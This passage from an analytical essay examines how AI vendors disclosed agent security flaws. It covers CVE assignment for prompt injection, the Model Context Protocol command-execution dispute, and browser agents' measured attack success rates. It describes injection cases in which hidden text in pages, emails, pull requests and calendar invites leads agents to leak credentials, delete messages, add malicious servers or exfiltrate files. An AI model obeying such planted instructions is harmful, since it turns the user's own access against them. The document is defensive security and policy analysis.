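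Developers can also use an advisory to directly address users who have pinned a version. Google did this on 24 April 2026, nine days after Guan's publication, in a notice about a different flaw in Gemini CLI. In the notice, as reproduced in Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-37208*, Google explained that its GitHub Action normally fetches the latest version of Gemini CLI, and urged anyone who had specified a version to upgrade and check the job's settings. A few sentences like these from Anthropic in November would have addressed much of Guan's complaint.

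Users also needed advice about attacks that might already have happened. Installing a fix does not disable a key that someone has already stolen, and Lyons notes that an attacker could remove the visible traces of this attack afterwards, so a maintainer who saw nothing odd on the project's page could not rule one out. Replacing the credentials would have been easy for most projects, but their maintainers first had to know there was a reason to do it.

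Companies sometimes fix flaws quietly to avoid alerting attackers, which is a weak reason when the software's code is public. Anyone can read Anthropic's repair in the project's history, and, as Silvanovich warned, attackers can learn of a flaw from its patch. A quiet fix in a public project may therefore alert people who look for weaknesses in code changes without informing ordinary users.

### The case against an identifier for every injection

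There are respectable reasons not to give every prompt injection a number. One is NVIDIA's objection that the number would only restate something true of every model. The Next Web cites a January 2026 analysis of 78 studies in which attacks that adapted to the defences succeeded more than 85 per cent of the time. Every coding agent tested was vulnerable, so separate entries for each product would repeat the same fact.

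The entries would also be hard to use. An administrator normally clears a scanner's alert by installing the fixed version. If no version is safe, the alert never goes away, and people learn to ignore it or switch it off. They may then miss other alerts they could have acted on. This seems to me the most practical objection, because it concerns the users whom identifiers are meant to help.

A vendor could add that it never supported the dangerous use. The CVE Program has drawn up a trial scheme, the *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*, that would let leading AI companies issue identifiers for flaws they find in other people's products. Under the pilot, a company should not assign an identifier if untrusted input can reach the flaw only in an installation that is unsupported or has little real-world relevance. The pilot does not govern reports about the AI companies'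 own agents, but Anthropic could borrow the reasoning, since its documentation tells people not to use the reviewer on untrusted pull requests. However, public projects ordinarily receive pull requests from strangers, and those are the ones that most need a security review.

The programme's working group on AI has looked for a middle position. *No CVE, No Problem*, by the security company Zafran, describes the group's early conclusions. Injections that merely get past a detector generally should not receive identifiers, but those that produce a familiar security weakness, such as exposure of personal data, can. In October 2025 the group presented its draft playbook to the CVE Board, whose members discussed the need for precise guidance on distinguishing vulnerabilities from weaknesses and exploits. They had not yet decided whether to publish the playbook as a white paper or a blog post.

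The general rules already address some of the objections. In the edition in force since 25 August 2026, the CVE Program forbids numbering authorities to decide whether to assign an identifier based solely on the type of technology, and it names AI as an example. They should assign an identifier whether or not a fix exists. Listing fixed versions is recommended but not required, and a record can describe the affected product by date or by version. If an authority cannot decide after an honest effort, it should assign an identifier so that people can identify and discuss the problem.

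The rules also allow a single identifier to cover all products that are vulnerable because they rely on another product's functionality, if there is no secure way to use that functionality. This can avoid thousands of duplicates. Somebody could try to apply this rule to a language model that many agents share. I doubt that such an entry would help an administrator much, because it would apply to nearly everything and contain no recommendations. The objection to assigning an identifier to prompt injection in general therefore still seems sound.

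It is much weaker against the flaws Guan reported. Anthropic's reviewer started with no restriction on its tools and with access to all the secrets in its environment. GitHub's filter protected only part of the runtime. Programmers can describe and change both without first teaching a model to ignore hidden instructions. Google's case is harder because its agent published a key after an attacker persuaded it to disregard its instructions, and Google's first fix was to add more instructions. Even there, the theft depended on the agent having a secret it could disclose. By the working group's test, as Zafran describes it, the theft of credentials looks like a familiar security weakness in all three cases.

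### Flaws that did receive identifiers

Within ten weeks of Guan's publication, Claude Code and Gemini CLI both received identifiers for other flaws. The CVE Program's *Claude Code* (2026), the official record of CVE-2026-54316, appeared on 23 June. Claude Code's list of sites it could contact without asking the user included all of Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. Anyone can publish there, so an attacker who had already slipped instructions into material the agent read could use the site to get data out. The record classes the main weakness as an overly permissive list and rates it 6.0, or medium.

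This flaw resembles the one in Anthropic's reviewer. Exploiting either required a prompt injection, and both did more harm because the agent had more freedom than it needed. The June flaw still received an identifier because the record concerns the list, which had a beginning, an end and a fixed version. Anthropic could have described the reviewer's unrestricted tools in the same way. Instead, a medium-severity flaw received an advisory and an identifier, while one that Anthropic itself had rated critical received neither. The two scores may come from different versions of the scale, but that would hardly explain the difference in treatment.

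Gemini CLI is less useful as a precedent because its flaw was at the product level. The CVE Program's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Gemini CLI CI/CD Workflows* (2026) records the flaw as CVE-2026-12537, with the maximum score of 10, and mentions no injection of instructions into the model. The program that launches Gemini CLI's container mishandled a settings file, so an attacker could run code on the host machine before the sandbox started. VPN Central, in *Google fixes critical Gemini CLI flaw that could execute commands*, found no identifier in Google's advisory of 24 April, and the official record did not appear until two months later. Since this delay affected even a conventional flaw with the highest possible score, a missing identifier does not always mean that a company has considered assigning one and decided against it.

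A flaw in GitLab, a competitor of GitHub, is a more direct answer to the objection about safe versions. CIRCL classifies the flaw as a failure to neutralise input used in prompting a language model, yet the entry still gives exact version ranges, such as 17.7 up to but not including 17.7.4. Version 17.7.4 presumably did not stop the model from following hidden instructions, but GitLab could evidently identify it as a release that closed the reported route. Administrators can use that information as long as they don't take it as a promise that no other route exists.

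Companies often treat hosted services differently from software they distribute. OpenAI generally assigns identifiers to flaws in software it distributes, including those that require users to act, but not to flaws on its own servers. This is a sensible starting point, since users can't update a company's servers themselves. It would favour assigning identifiers to flaws in Anthropic's and Google's agents, because users choose which version to run, and count against assigning one to the flaw in Copilot, which runs on GitHub's infrastructure.

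But Microsoft, GitHub's owner, departed from that custom when it assigned CVE-2026-21520 to a prompt injection flaw in Copilot Studio, its hosted product for building agents. Neither the hosting nor the prompt injection ruled out a CVE number. The patch was later reported to be incomplete. This partly supports the sceptics, because customers who see a numbered flaw with a patch may assume the danger is over. It is also a good reason to have the number, since customers and researchers can use it to say exactly which fix failed. Under the CVE Program's rules, an authority may treat what an incomplete fix leaves behind as a new vulnerability or keep using the existing identifier.

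A vendor's refusal to assign an identifier need not be final either. Once a flaw is public, the vendor that normally covers the product has 72 hours to respond to a request for one. If it declines or does not answer, a supervising body in the programme must decide whether a vulnerability exists and, if so, have another authority assign the identifier. A researcher in Guan's position could use this procedure now, but users would still have to wait for him to publish the flaw.

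### Whether a line in the documentation is disclosure

Anthropic's documentation did warn users that the reviewer is "not hardened against prompt injection attacks" and should be used only on trusted pull requests. It also recommends a GitHub setting that requires a maintainer to approve every outside contributor's job before it runs. This advice is franker than most product documentation, and it was available before Guan published. A new customer who followed it would have been considerably safer, particularly because the malicious text in Guan's attack on this agent was visible to anyone who looked.

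Under the CVE Program's rules, numbering authorities should normally treat insecure default settings as vulnerabilities, but may make an exception for defaults that are consistently well documented and widely known. Anthropic can argue that its defaults are well documented. It is doubtful that they are widely known, since a warning on a product page becomes widely known only if people have a reason to reread the page after installing the product.

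Researchers at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026 showed how they had stolen credentials and run code through Claude Code, Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex in the vendors' own GitHub projects, according to eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026*. The companies had shipped similar default configurations to customers, who could be exposed to the same attacks. Anthropic's warning may not cover those same settings. Still, if the companies that make the agents can leave their own projects open to attack, they should not expect a paragraph of advice to protect every customer.

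The larger problem is that readers of the warning learn only that the product lacks a protection, and not that a researcher has used the gap to steal keys, that Anthropic rated the result 9.4, or that the company has since changed the software. A reader might reasonably take "not hardened" to mean a theoretical weakness and put off dealing with it until next month. If she knew about the demonstrated theft, she would have a reason to change the settings and replace the keys today.

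I don't think the line in the documentation amounts to disclosure of Guan's flaw. Customers should hear about a residual risk before they install the product, and the line may be the right way to tell them that the agent can follow hidden instructions. It also comes close to saying that the agent was behaving as intended. Once someone has demonstrated a serious theft, existing users need a dated advisory that describes the affected setup in general terms, lists the versions that changed, and advises them on replacing credentials. Anthropic could have published one in November without revealing how the attack worked.

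The advisory should include an identifier when the vendor can identify a specific excessive permission or a specific failure to protect a secret, as it could with at least two of these agents. The AI companies may soon have to apply a similar standard to everyone else. Under the CVE Program's trial scheme, any public disclosure that meets the assignment criteria should receive an identifier and a record, no matter how low its severity.

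## The Model Context Protocol: a weakness its authors call intended behaviour

OX Security counted ten products built on the Model Context Protocol (MCP) that had received CVE identifiers by April 2026 because an attacker could make them run any command. OX blamed one design decision in the protocol and asked Anthropic, which created MCP, to change it. Anthropic declined and called the behaviour "expected". GitHub had defended a single product, its Copilot agent, in much the same way, but a decision about MCP affects everyone who builds on the protocol.

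### How the local connection mode works

MCP is a shared format for connecting AI models to outside tools and data. A developer who builds a calendar tool for it can expect the tool to work in many AI applications without new code for each. Anthropic launched the protocol in 2024, according to Computing's *Flaw in Anthropic's MCP putting 200k servers at risk, researchers claim*. VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* (2026) reports that OpenAI adopted it in March 2025 and Google DeepMind followed. In December 2025 Anthropic donated MCP to the Linux Foundation's new Agentic AI Foundation, so Anthropic no longer had sole control when OX published.

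A tool connects to an AI application through a program called an MCP server, which often runs on the user's own laptop. The server gives the application a list of functions, such as searching files or querying a database, that the model can then use. The Agentic AI Foundation describes two ways for an application to connect to a server. The application reaches a remote server over the web. It starts a local server itself as a subprocess (a program that another program launches and controls), and the two exchange messages over standard input and output, a mode called "stdio".

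There are good reasons for the application to start the program. A tool that reads files on a laptop usually has to run on that laptop, and most users would rather not launch it by hand. It is also more secure in one respect, because a stdio server communicates only with the application that started it, while other programs on the machine may be able to contact a server that listens on a network port. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* recommends stdio for local servers for this reason.

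To start a server, the application needs a command, meaning the name of a program and any options. Normally the developer writes the command into the code, or the user adds it to a settings file. The application then usually passes it to one of the official software development kits (SDKs), the code that developers use to build on MCP. The SDK runs whatever command it receives. If the command doesn't start an MCP server, the application gets an error, but only after the command has run. Anyone who can choose the command can therefore do whatever the application could do on that machine.

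### What OX Security reported

OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* describes four ways for an attacker to choose the command. The attacker could enter it in settings that a web-based AI tool left open, get past a filter meant to block dangerous commands, use prompt injection to make a coding tool add a server, or publish a malicious server in an online catalogue of servers. OX's researchers ran commands on six companies' live services, and nine of the eleven catalogues they tried accepted their test entry.

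OX sells security products, and the page that announces the flaw also advertises OX software that detects it. The page's headline figures, up to 200,000 servers and more than 150 million downloads, should be treated with caution. OX counts more than 7,000 publicly accessible servers and says up to 200,000 in total could be vulnerable, but it doesn't explain in the announcement how it got from the first number to the second. Penligent, another security vendor, points out that 200,000 is not a count of servers exposed to the internet. OX's method is clearer for LangFlow, an AI development tool owned by IBM. OX searched Shodan, an index of internet-connected devices, and found 915 publicly accessible copies.

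The download figure mostly measures how popular MCP is. Automated systems may download the same package every time they rebuild a program, so one team can account for thousands of downloads. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) put SDK downloads at more than 400 million a month, after a fourfold increase that year. That implies roughly 100 million a month in January, so OX's 150 million may be only a month or two of downloads. Most of these attacks also would not work against an application that always starts the same command, written by its own developer, however many people download it. Smimite, whose company makes an MCP server, likewise concluded in *The 'mother of all AI supply chains' advisory* that the finding was narrower than its headline.

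The list of CVE identifiers is firmer evidence. OX rates nine of the ten flaws critical and the tenth high. In April it listed three products as patched (LiteLLM, Bisheng and DocsGPT), six as "reported" and one as "warning". Bisheng and a product called Jaaz have the same CVE number in the list, which is presumably a misprint. OX also describes more than 30 separate disclosures, some of which went slowly. It reported the LangFlow flaw on 11 January 2026 and received its first direct acknowledgement on 18 March, 66 days later. The flaw let anyone who could reach a copy of LangFlow over the internet take over the machine running it, without needing an account.

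Windsurf, an AI code editor, is the only coding tool on the list, with CVE-2026-30615. Its agent could edit the file that listed the editor's MCP servers. Instructions hidden on a web page could make the agent add a server, which Windsurf then started without showing the user the change. OX calls this a "zero-click" attack, which is fair only in that nobody had to approve the change, because in OX's own account the victim first copies a prompt from the attacker's website. OX also considers Cursor, Claude Code, Microsoft's VS Code and Google's Gemini CLI vulnerable, but attacks on those tools require the user to do something, and OX lists no identifiers for them.

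### How Anthropic and the project defend the design

Anthropic's position is known mainly through OX's account. According to OX, Anthropic confirmed that the behaviour is by design, described it as a secure default, and held application developers responsible for cleaning any input before they use it in a command. OX directly quotes only the word "expected". ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector* quotes a fuller statement from Anthropic, but that statement seems to concern changes to files that a user has approved, not the design of the protocol. LangChain, whose widely used toolkit passes commands to the MCP SDK, also called the behaviour expected.

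Microsoft's main defence is in its product. Nine months before OX published, Delimarsky (2025) noted in *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation* that VS Code already asked users for consent before it installed a local server from a link. Cursor had a similar dialog. These dialogs may be part of the reason OX's attacks on those editors need some action from the user. Asking for consent is a reasonable defence for a coding tool, but it doesn't protect a company whose web service lets strangers edit the list of servers.

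Anthropic did at least reply to OX, and it did not object when OX said it would publish. Unlike Mindgard in its dealings with Cursor, OX knew the developer's position and could move on to the individual products.

The Model Context Protocol project makes the technical case more fully in its security policy, where it explains that a malicious local server "already has arbitrary code execution by virtue of being run" and that the SDK's stdio mode "is not a sandbox". The first statement is true of any program that a user installs. But the policy is about a server and an application attacking each other. In most of OX's cases, the attacker is a third party who chooses which program the application starts, and the policy's summary doesn't cover this kind of attack.

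### The argument for a change at the root

OX argues that the maintainers of a few SDKs could protect thousands of dependent projects with one change, and that not all of those projects' developers will add protection themselves. The second claim is hard to dispute, since ten products received identifiers for variations on the same mistake even though their developers had presumably read at least some of the documentation.

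Letta AI, a platform for building agents, shows how easy the mistake is to make. Its settings page offered only remote connections, but OX Security found that Letta's servers still accepted requests for the local mode, so a logged-in user could run commands on the company's production machines. Letta probably never meant to offer the local mode on its hosted service, and its developers may not have noticed it was still available.

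OX suggested two remedies to Anthropic. In the first, a developer would list the permitted commands in advance, and user input could only select from that list. The second was a setting with a deliberately alarming name, which a developer would have to switch on before the SDK would run arbitrary commands. This would force the developer to make a decision and give reviewers and automated scanners an obvious phrase to search for, though it wouldn't make any command safer. In its announcement, OX also mentions a third option, in which SDKs would start only servers described in a manifest, a file that declares in advance how to run them.

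### The argument for leaving it alone

The local mode exists to start a program somebody has chosen. MCP servers come in many programming languages and from many publishers, so the SDK's developers cannot know which commands are legitimate for a given user. Penligent points out that software has long started subprocesses. Most programming languages include a function for it, and if a website carelessly passes a visitor's text to that function, people blame the website, not the language.

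On this view, a filter in the SDK would either break the local mode or move the problem elsewhere. In OX's own example of correct use, the SDK starts Python, which can run almost any code. A list of permitted programs would have to include Python to avoid blocking a great many servers, but an attacker could then often succeed by changing what Python runs.

Flowise, a tool for building AI applications, had already tried something like this by allowing only certain commands and removing special characters. OX got past both measures in a single step. The vulnerability listed for another product, Upsonic, also involves a way around a list of permitted commands. OX reasonably presents Flowise as proof that individual projects can't fix the problem with their own filters. But the same evidence counts against the "command allowlist" that OX recommends for the official SDKs, at least if the list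 contains only program names. A list of complete commands would be safer, because the attacker could choose only among commands the developer had already approved.

OX's four routes also differ a good deal in how much a change to the SDKs would help.

| Route to the attack | Likely effect of a change in the SDKs | Who else could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger edits the settings of a web-based tool | Large if the tool never needed the local mode; small if its developers switch it on anyway | The tool's developers, by requiring a login and fixing the commands |
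| An attacker gets past a filter | Small with a list of program names; large with a list of complete commands | The tool's developers |
| Prompt injection makes a coding tool add a server | Small, because users need to add servers of their own | The tool's vendor, by showing every change and asking first |
| A user installs a malicious server from a catalogue | Almost none, because the user chose to run it | The catalogue's operators and, to some extent, the user |

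OX's claim that one change would "instantly" protect every dependent project is therefore too strong. The change would not stop some attacks, and developers would first have to move to the new SDK and release their own updates. Some users would remain unprotected for years because they pin old versions.

### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

The SDKs' maintainers can make the danger visible with less effort than anyone else. Adding a warning or a required setting once would take them very little work compared with 30 rounds of private disclosure to projects that may not answer. But the maintainers can't tell whether the person who supplies a command is the laptop's owner or a stranger. The application's developers know that, or should, and they can restrict the commands without breaking other people's software. They would still have a duty to do so even if the SDK came with a warning.

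The user is badly placed to do either. She can avoid obscure catalogues and decline servers she doesn't need. But a consent dialog may show her a long command she can't judge, and Delimarsky lists users approving malicious commands despite warnings among the remaining risks. A user of a hosted service like Letta never sees the command at all. Companies should not count her approval as a complete defence, though requiring it is much better than what Windsurf offered.

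Anthropic describes the design as a secure default, which is right in the simplest case, where a developer writes a fixed command for a trusted program, but wrong for a web service that takes its settings from strangers. The SDK treats both cases identically and doesn't warn developers when they move from one to the other. The relevant field in OX's example is called "command", which ought to make an experienced programmer cautious. But people who think of the task as connecting to a server may not expect a program to run even when the connection fails.

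This default is riskier in an agent than in older software. Developers of an ordinary editor can reasonably assume that a change to its settings file came from the user. Windsurf's agent could also change that file, and it read web pages written by strangers, so it was no longer safe to assume that the user had chosen the program. Windsurf's developers were best placed to notice this, because they had given the agent access to the file.

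The project's defence is weakest on whether developers had a clear warning. Delimarsky wrote in July 2025 that developers "may unknowingly create vulnerable installation flows" because the specification had no explicit security requirements for them. He was writing about servers that users install with one click, but he had identified the same basic danger, that someone else's command would run without the user's knowledge. Mohiuddin goes further in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, arguing that the MCP specification contains no binding security requirements. That is too sweeping for the current version, which requires some checks during login, but it is true of the page on the local mode. Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026) covers line breaks, error output and shutdown in detail, but contains no instruction for developers to control who can choose the program.

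OX goes too far in calling this a vulnerability at the core of MCP, since a developer can use the local mode safely with a fixed command. The CVE Program's exception for shared identifiers therefore doesn't apply, and separate identifiers for the ten products were the right choice. But Anthropic's answer was also too narrow. A component can work as designed and still lead many competent developers to make the same serious mistake. Once its authors know this is happening, they should at least put a warning where developers will see it, and a required setting for arbitrary commands would be better.

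The main drawback of such a setting is that local servers that work today would stop working after an SDK upgrade until the developer added a line of code. That is a real nuisance for a protocol this popular, but the maintainers could show a warning for a year before enforcing the setting. They have recently asked developers to accept much larger changes.

### What the maintainers have changed since April 2026

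The Model Context Protocol's maintainers released a new version of the specification on 28 July 2026 that left the local mode essentially unchanged. An application still launches the server as a subprocess, and the specification sets no limit on the command used to launch it. The release post lists several security improvements, but these concern how applications log in to remote services. For example, an application must now check which login service issued a response before acting on it, which prevents one kind of mix-up attack. Akamai, which sells security products, concluded from the new specification that critical security boundaries were now entirely the developers' responsibility. Akamai was referring mainly to other new features, but the same is true of the local mode.

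That release removed the protocol's built-in sessions and the opening handshake between application and server, both of which existing software relied on. The maintainers published migration notes and adopted a policy of giving at least twelve months' notice before removing a feature. They were evidently willing to break existing software to help MCP run at a larger scale, so it would be hard for them to argue that one extra line for local servers is too much to ask.

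The project's security guidance is more demanding than the specification's page on stdio. Applications that offer one-click installation must show the user the exact command in full, describe it as potentially dangerous and wait for approval. They should also run the server in a sandbox with few privileges. These rules are sensible, but OX's report had little to do with them, because the consent requirements come from Delimarsky's proposal of the previous year. As written, the rules also apply only to one-click installation, so they may not cover an agent that quietly adds a server to a settings file, as Windsurf's did.

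The guidance also describes how an attacker could use a flaw in a web page to take control of the user's machine when a separate proxy program starts the local servers. It recommends sandboxes, logging and extra authorisation for dangerous commands. But it first states that the stdio mode "is not inherently vulnerable", so the project has not changed its position on the main dispute.

The project now has a Security Interest Group that works on problems close to those OX raised. According to the Model Context Protocol project, these include how to isolate local servers and how applications can verify the programs they start. The group can assess a proposal and pass it to the people responsible, but it doesn't control the SDKs. For defects that the project accepts, its security policy is better than what many vendors offer. Maintainers who receive a report about one SDK check whether the others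 share the flaw and coordinate the fixes and advisories. This process doesn't help with behaviour the project considers intentional.

The next version of the specification is due on 30 March 2027, according to the Model Context Protocol blog. Proposals must be final about two and a half months earlier, so a new rule on local commands would have to be ready by mid-January. A warning in the documentation presumably wouldn't have to wait for that release.

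## Browser agents released with a weakness their makers had measured

Anthropic defended MCP's local mode as expected behaviour, but it was much franker about the weakness in its browser agent. In August 2025 it attacked its Chrome extension and found that 23.6% of the attacks worked. New safeguards cut the figure to 11.2%, and Anthropic released the extension to 1,000 customers.

A browser agent works with the user's existing logins, so an instruction hidden on one page can make it open her email on another. OpenAI took the same risk with ChatGPT Atlas, a complete browser, as did the AI search company Perplexity with its browser Comet. No company could remove the flaw, because it lies in the model. Each had to decide whether to release the product anyway and what to tell its users.

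### What the makers told users at launch

Anthropic gave its customers the most information. Its *Piloting Claude in Chrome* (2025) reports both figures and the conditions behind them. The company ran 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios, with the agent in an "autonomous mode" where it acts without asking for approval each time. In one successful attack, an email disguised as a security notice got Claude to delete the user's messages. Anthropic blocked the agent from financial sites and some other categories of sites, kept a confirmation step for purchases and other risky actions, and advised customers not to use the extension for financial, legal or medical matters. It also wrote that it still had to fix some vulnerabilities before a general release.

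The programmer Simon Willison (2025) called 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate". That seems right for an agent working unsupervised in somebody's inbox. But Anthropic did not recommend autonomous mode, and the rate was presumably lower when a person had to approve the risky steps. Anthropic also expanded access to the extension gradually, to up to 10,000 subscribers in September, everyone on its Max plan in November, and its other paid plans in December.

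OpenAI released Atlas more widely, offering the browser on 21 October 2025 to its users on macOS, including those on the free plan, though only paying customers got the agent. OpenAI warned in *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) that hidden instructions could lead the agent to steal data from sites where the user had logged in, and that its safeguards would not stop every attack. The agent could not run code in the browser, download files, or reach other programs and files on the computer. Users could also run the agent logged out, so that it had no access to their accounts.

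OpenAI gave no attack success rate in the launch post. It mentioned thousands of hours of red-teaming (people attacking the product to test it) and referred to the system card, a developer's report on a product's tests and risks, for its earlier ChatGPT agent. A day later its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, wrote on Twitter that prompt injection was an unsolved problem. Willison (2025), in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, welcomed the admission and tested one of the protections Stuckey described, which was meant to pause the agent on sensitive sites unless the user was watching. The agent carried on when he switched to another application, both on GitHub and on an online bank's site. This was one person's quick test, but OpenAI had specifically promised the pause for financial institutions.

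Perplexity knew about the problem by August 2025, when Brave, which makes a competing browser, disclosed a prompt injection flaw in Comet. Perplexity's head of communications said the company had fixed the flaw and had worked directly with Brave, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. Two months later, Brave found another way to attack Comet. Perplexity's statement may well have been true of the first flaw, but a user could easily have taken it to mean the danger was over. OpenAI and Anthropic handled this better because they warned users to expect attacks that nobody had found yet.

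### What OpenAI did after calling the problem unlikely to be solved

Two months after the launch, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection "is unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It compared the problem to scams and social engineering on the web, which people must also keep defending against. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, wrote that the admission raised questions about whether agents can ever operate safely across the open web. Stuckey had already called the problem unsolved in October, but after the December statement customers could no longer assume that they only had to wait for a fix.

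OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) also describes how the company was addressing the weakness. OpenAI built an automated attacker, a language model trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded successful attacks. The attacker drafts an injection and sends it to a simulator, which shows how the browser agent would react. It can revise and retest the draft several times before settling on a final attack. The simulator also returns the agent's private reasoning, which gives OpenAI's attacker an advantage over outside attackers, who cannot see it.

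The attacker found ways to steer the agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps, and used some strategies that OpenAI had not seen from human testers or in outside reports. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent's model against these attacks, gave it to all Atlas users, and strengthened the safeguards around it. But OpenAI published no success rate from before or after the update, so customers could not tell how much safer the update made them.

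OpenAI's own demonstration also casts doubt on part of its advice. It told users to give the agent specific tasks and avoid broad requests such as dealing with all their email. The user in the demonstration asked only for an out-of-office reply, but the agent came across a malicious message in the inbox and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead. Narrow requests probably do make attacks harder, as OpenAI claims, but this one did not prevent the attack.

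### How to read an attack success rate

A low success rate per attempt can still be poor protection against an attacker who tries many times. If an attacker sends 100 emails, each with an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that all of them fail is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. The attacker therefore has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that, with improved safeguards, 1.4% of the attacks that Claude Opus 4.5 encountered succeeded. The automated attacker had 100 attempts in each test environment and could combine techniques already known to work. If those attempts were independent, 100 of them would give the attacker about a 76% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic acknowledged that even a 1% rate was a meaningful risk.

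Real attempts are not independent, though. The same attack on the same model tends to produce similar results each time, and some situations are much easier to exploit than others. Each rate in Anthropic's November chart comes from roughly 2,200 to 3,200 attempts, so 1.4% means about 30 to 45 successes. They could all have come from one badly exposed environment, or nearly every environment could have failed once or twice. The average would be the same either way, but the difference matters to a user whose work resembles the badly exposed environment.

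VentureBeat reports figures from the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, for which Anthropic attacked an agent that operated a graphical interface. Without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%. With safeguards, the rate after 200 attempts was 57.1%. If attempts without safeguards had been independent, eight would have been enough to reach 79%, so presumably some scenarios gave way almost at once and others held up however many times the attacker tried.

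Dependence can also help attackers. An attacker who learns from each failure can do better on the fiftieth attempt than on the first. Because customers of one product mostly run the same few models, wording that works against one customer's agent will probably work against many others until the vendor notices it.

Attack success rates from different tests can't be compared, even when one company runs both tests. Anthropic later moved to a harder test with stronger attacks from professional red-teamers. On that test, 16.7% of attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 with the best safeguards available in November 2025, more than ten times the 1.4% Anthropic had published that month. The rate was higher because the attacks were better, not because the model had become worse. Someone who compared the 1.4% with a competitor's 5% would have learned almost nothing about which browser to trust.

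| Date | Model and safeguards | Test | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Launch version in autonomous mode, before and after new safeguards | 123 cases in 29 scenarios | 23.6%, then 11.2% |
| November 2025 | Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards | Automated attacker, 100 attempts per environment | 1.4% |
| 2026, general release | Opus 4.5 with the safeguards of November 2025 | Stronger attacks from professional red-teamers | 16.7% |
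| 2026, general release | Opus 5 without additional safeguards | The same stronger attacks | 3.8% |
| 2026, general release | Fable 5 with all safeguards | The same stronger attacks | 0.3% |
| 2026, general release | Opus 5 with all safeguards | The same stronger attacks | 0% |

The last four rows are comparable and show a large improvement. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* attributes this to better training, probes that scan web content for likely injections before Claude acts on it, and a classifier that checks each action against the user's request. The few attacks that succeeded against Fable 5 were all in low-severity scenarios. Anthropic also retired the test it had developed for the pilot because none of the test's attacks still worked against its newest models.

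These rates count only attacks that reached the model. An agent that never opens the malicious email isn't exposed to it, so a user's risk on a given task can be lower than the rate. Anthropic was right to state this limitation next to the results.

The system card for Opus 5 reports no successful attacks across 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder. That is a very good result, but if each scenario were an independent draw from the attacks people face, a true success rate of about 2.3% would still produce it about one time in twenty. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against Opus 4.8. Anthropic's safety guide tells users that attacks on Opus 4.8 succeed less than 0.08% of the time. That figure comes from a test that combined techniques already known to work, so it is weak evidence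 about new ones.

TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that, in results OpenAI published, attacks sent directly in the chat rarely worked on GPT-5.6, while attacks through tools and outside content worked more often. The higher rate is the relevant one for browser agents because they mostly encounter hidden instructions in web pages and email.

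### The flaws in Comet

On 22 October 2025, the day after OpenAI launched Atlas, Zenity Labs reported that outsiders could take control of Comet. If a user asked the agent to deal with a malicious calendar invitation, the invitation could make it read files on the user's computer and send their contents to an attacker. In a second attack, the agent opened the user's 1Password account, which held her other passwords. Zenity Labs (2026) published both attacks on 3 March 2026.

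Perplexity was slow to answer. Khushal's forum post *PerplexedBrowser* reproduces Zenity's timeline. The bounty platform Bugcrowd took a month to change the report's severity to P1, and Perplexity acknowledged the vulnerability on 4 December, six weeks after the report. The first fix came on 23 January 2026, 93 days after the report and three days past Project Zero's usual deadline. Zenity found a way around it, and Perplexity released a second fix in February, according to The Decoder's *A calendar invite is all it took to hijack Perplexity's Comet browser*. Zenity waited for both fixes before publishing, and described the companies' responses as constructive.

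Perplexity's repair used ordinary code to block Comet from local files for all users, so it did not depend on the model recognising attacks. Zenity praised this approach because the model no longer decides whether to open those files. Zenity's co-founder Michael Bargury had insisted that the problem "is not a bug" but inherent in agents. That is fair for the hijacking, but giving Comet access to files was a separate choice that Perplexity could reverse. OpenAI had shipped Atlas with the same restriction.

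Users could not rely on Comet to warn them in time. Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* reports that the agent recognised something was wrong only after the data had left the computer. Zenity sells products that monitor agents, so it has an interest in stressing this delay, but the order of events supports its point.

The protection for passwords was weaker. Users could block Comet from sensitive sites, and 1Password added options to turn off automatic sign-in and require confirmation before filling in a password. Users had to configure all of these themselves. 1Password published a security advisory, which at least gave its customers a reason to check the settings.

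### The flaws in Claude for Chrome

In late April 2026 the security firm LayerX found a product-level flaw in Anthropic's extension that let any other extension in the user's browser give Claude instructions, even one with no special permissions. Anthropic replied that it already knew of the issue and would fix it in the next version, but LayerX considered the fix partial.

In May Anthropic limited outside callers of its browser extension to nine preset tasks, so another extension could no longer write its own instructions. But three of the nine tasks read the user's email, documents or calendar, and Manifold Security found that another extension could still start these tasks as if the user had asked. It reported this to Anthropic on 21 May, along with a second weakness in how Anthropic's extension set its permissions.

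Anthropic acknowledged both reports the next day and then closed them. It treated the first as part of LayerX's earlier report, which it said still awaited a complete fix. It closed the second as informative, because only the extension could set the permission. That was a reasonable judgment of urgency, because nobody had found a way to exploit the second weakness from outside. Closing the first report is harder to excuse, because Anthropic had marked the internal report that should have covered the fix as resolved before 9 June, but Manifold found the same code in the version current on 7 July, eight releases after the one it had tested.

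The Hacker News (2026) examined that version and confirmed both weaknesses. As of 14 July, it found no patch, CVE identifier or advisory. Manifold rated the first flaw 7.7 in the default mode, where the user had to approve the task, and 9.6 for customers who had switched on "Act without asking". The researchers believed one line of code would fix it.

Anthropic's published rates measured how well Claude resisted hidden instructions, and the results were improving quickly. But a customer who followed those rates would not have learned about this flaw in the extension, which attackers could exploit without fooling the model.

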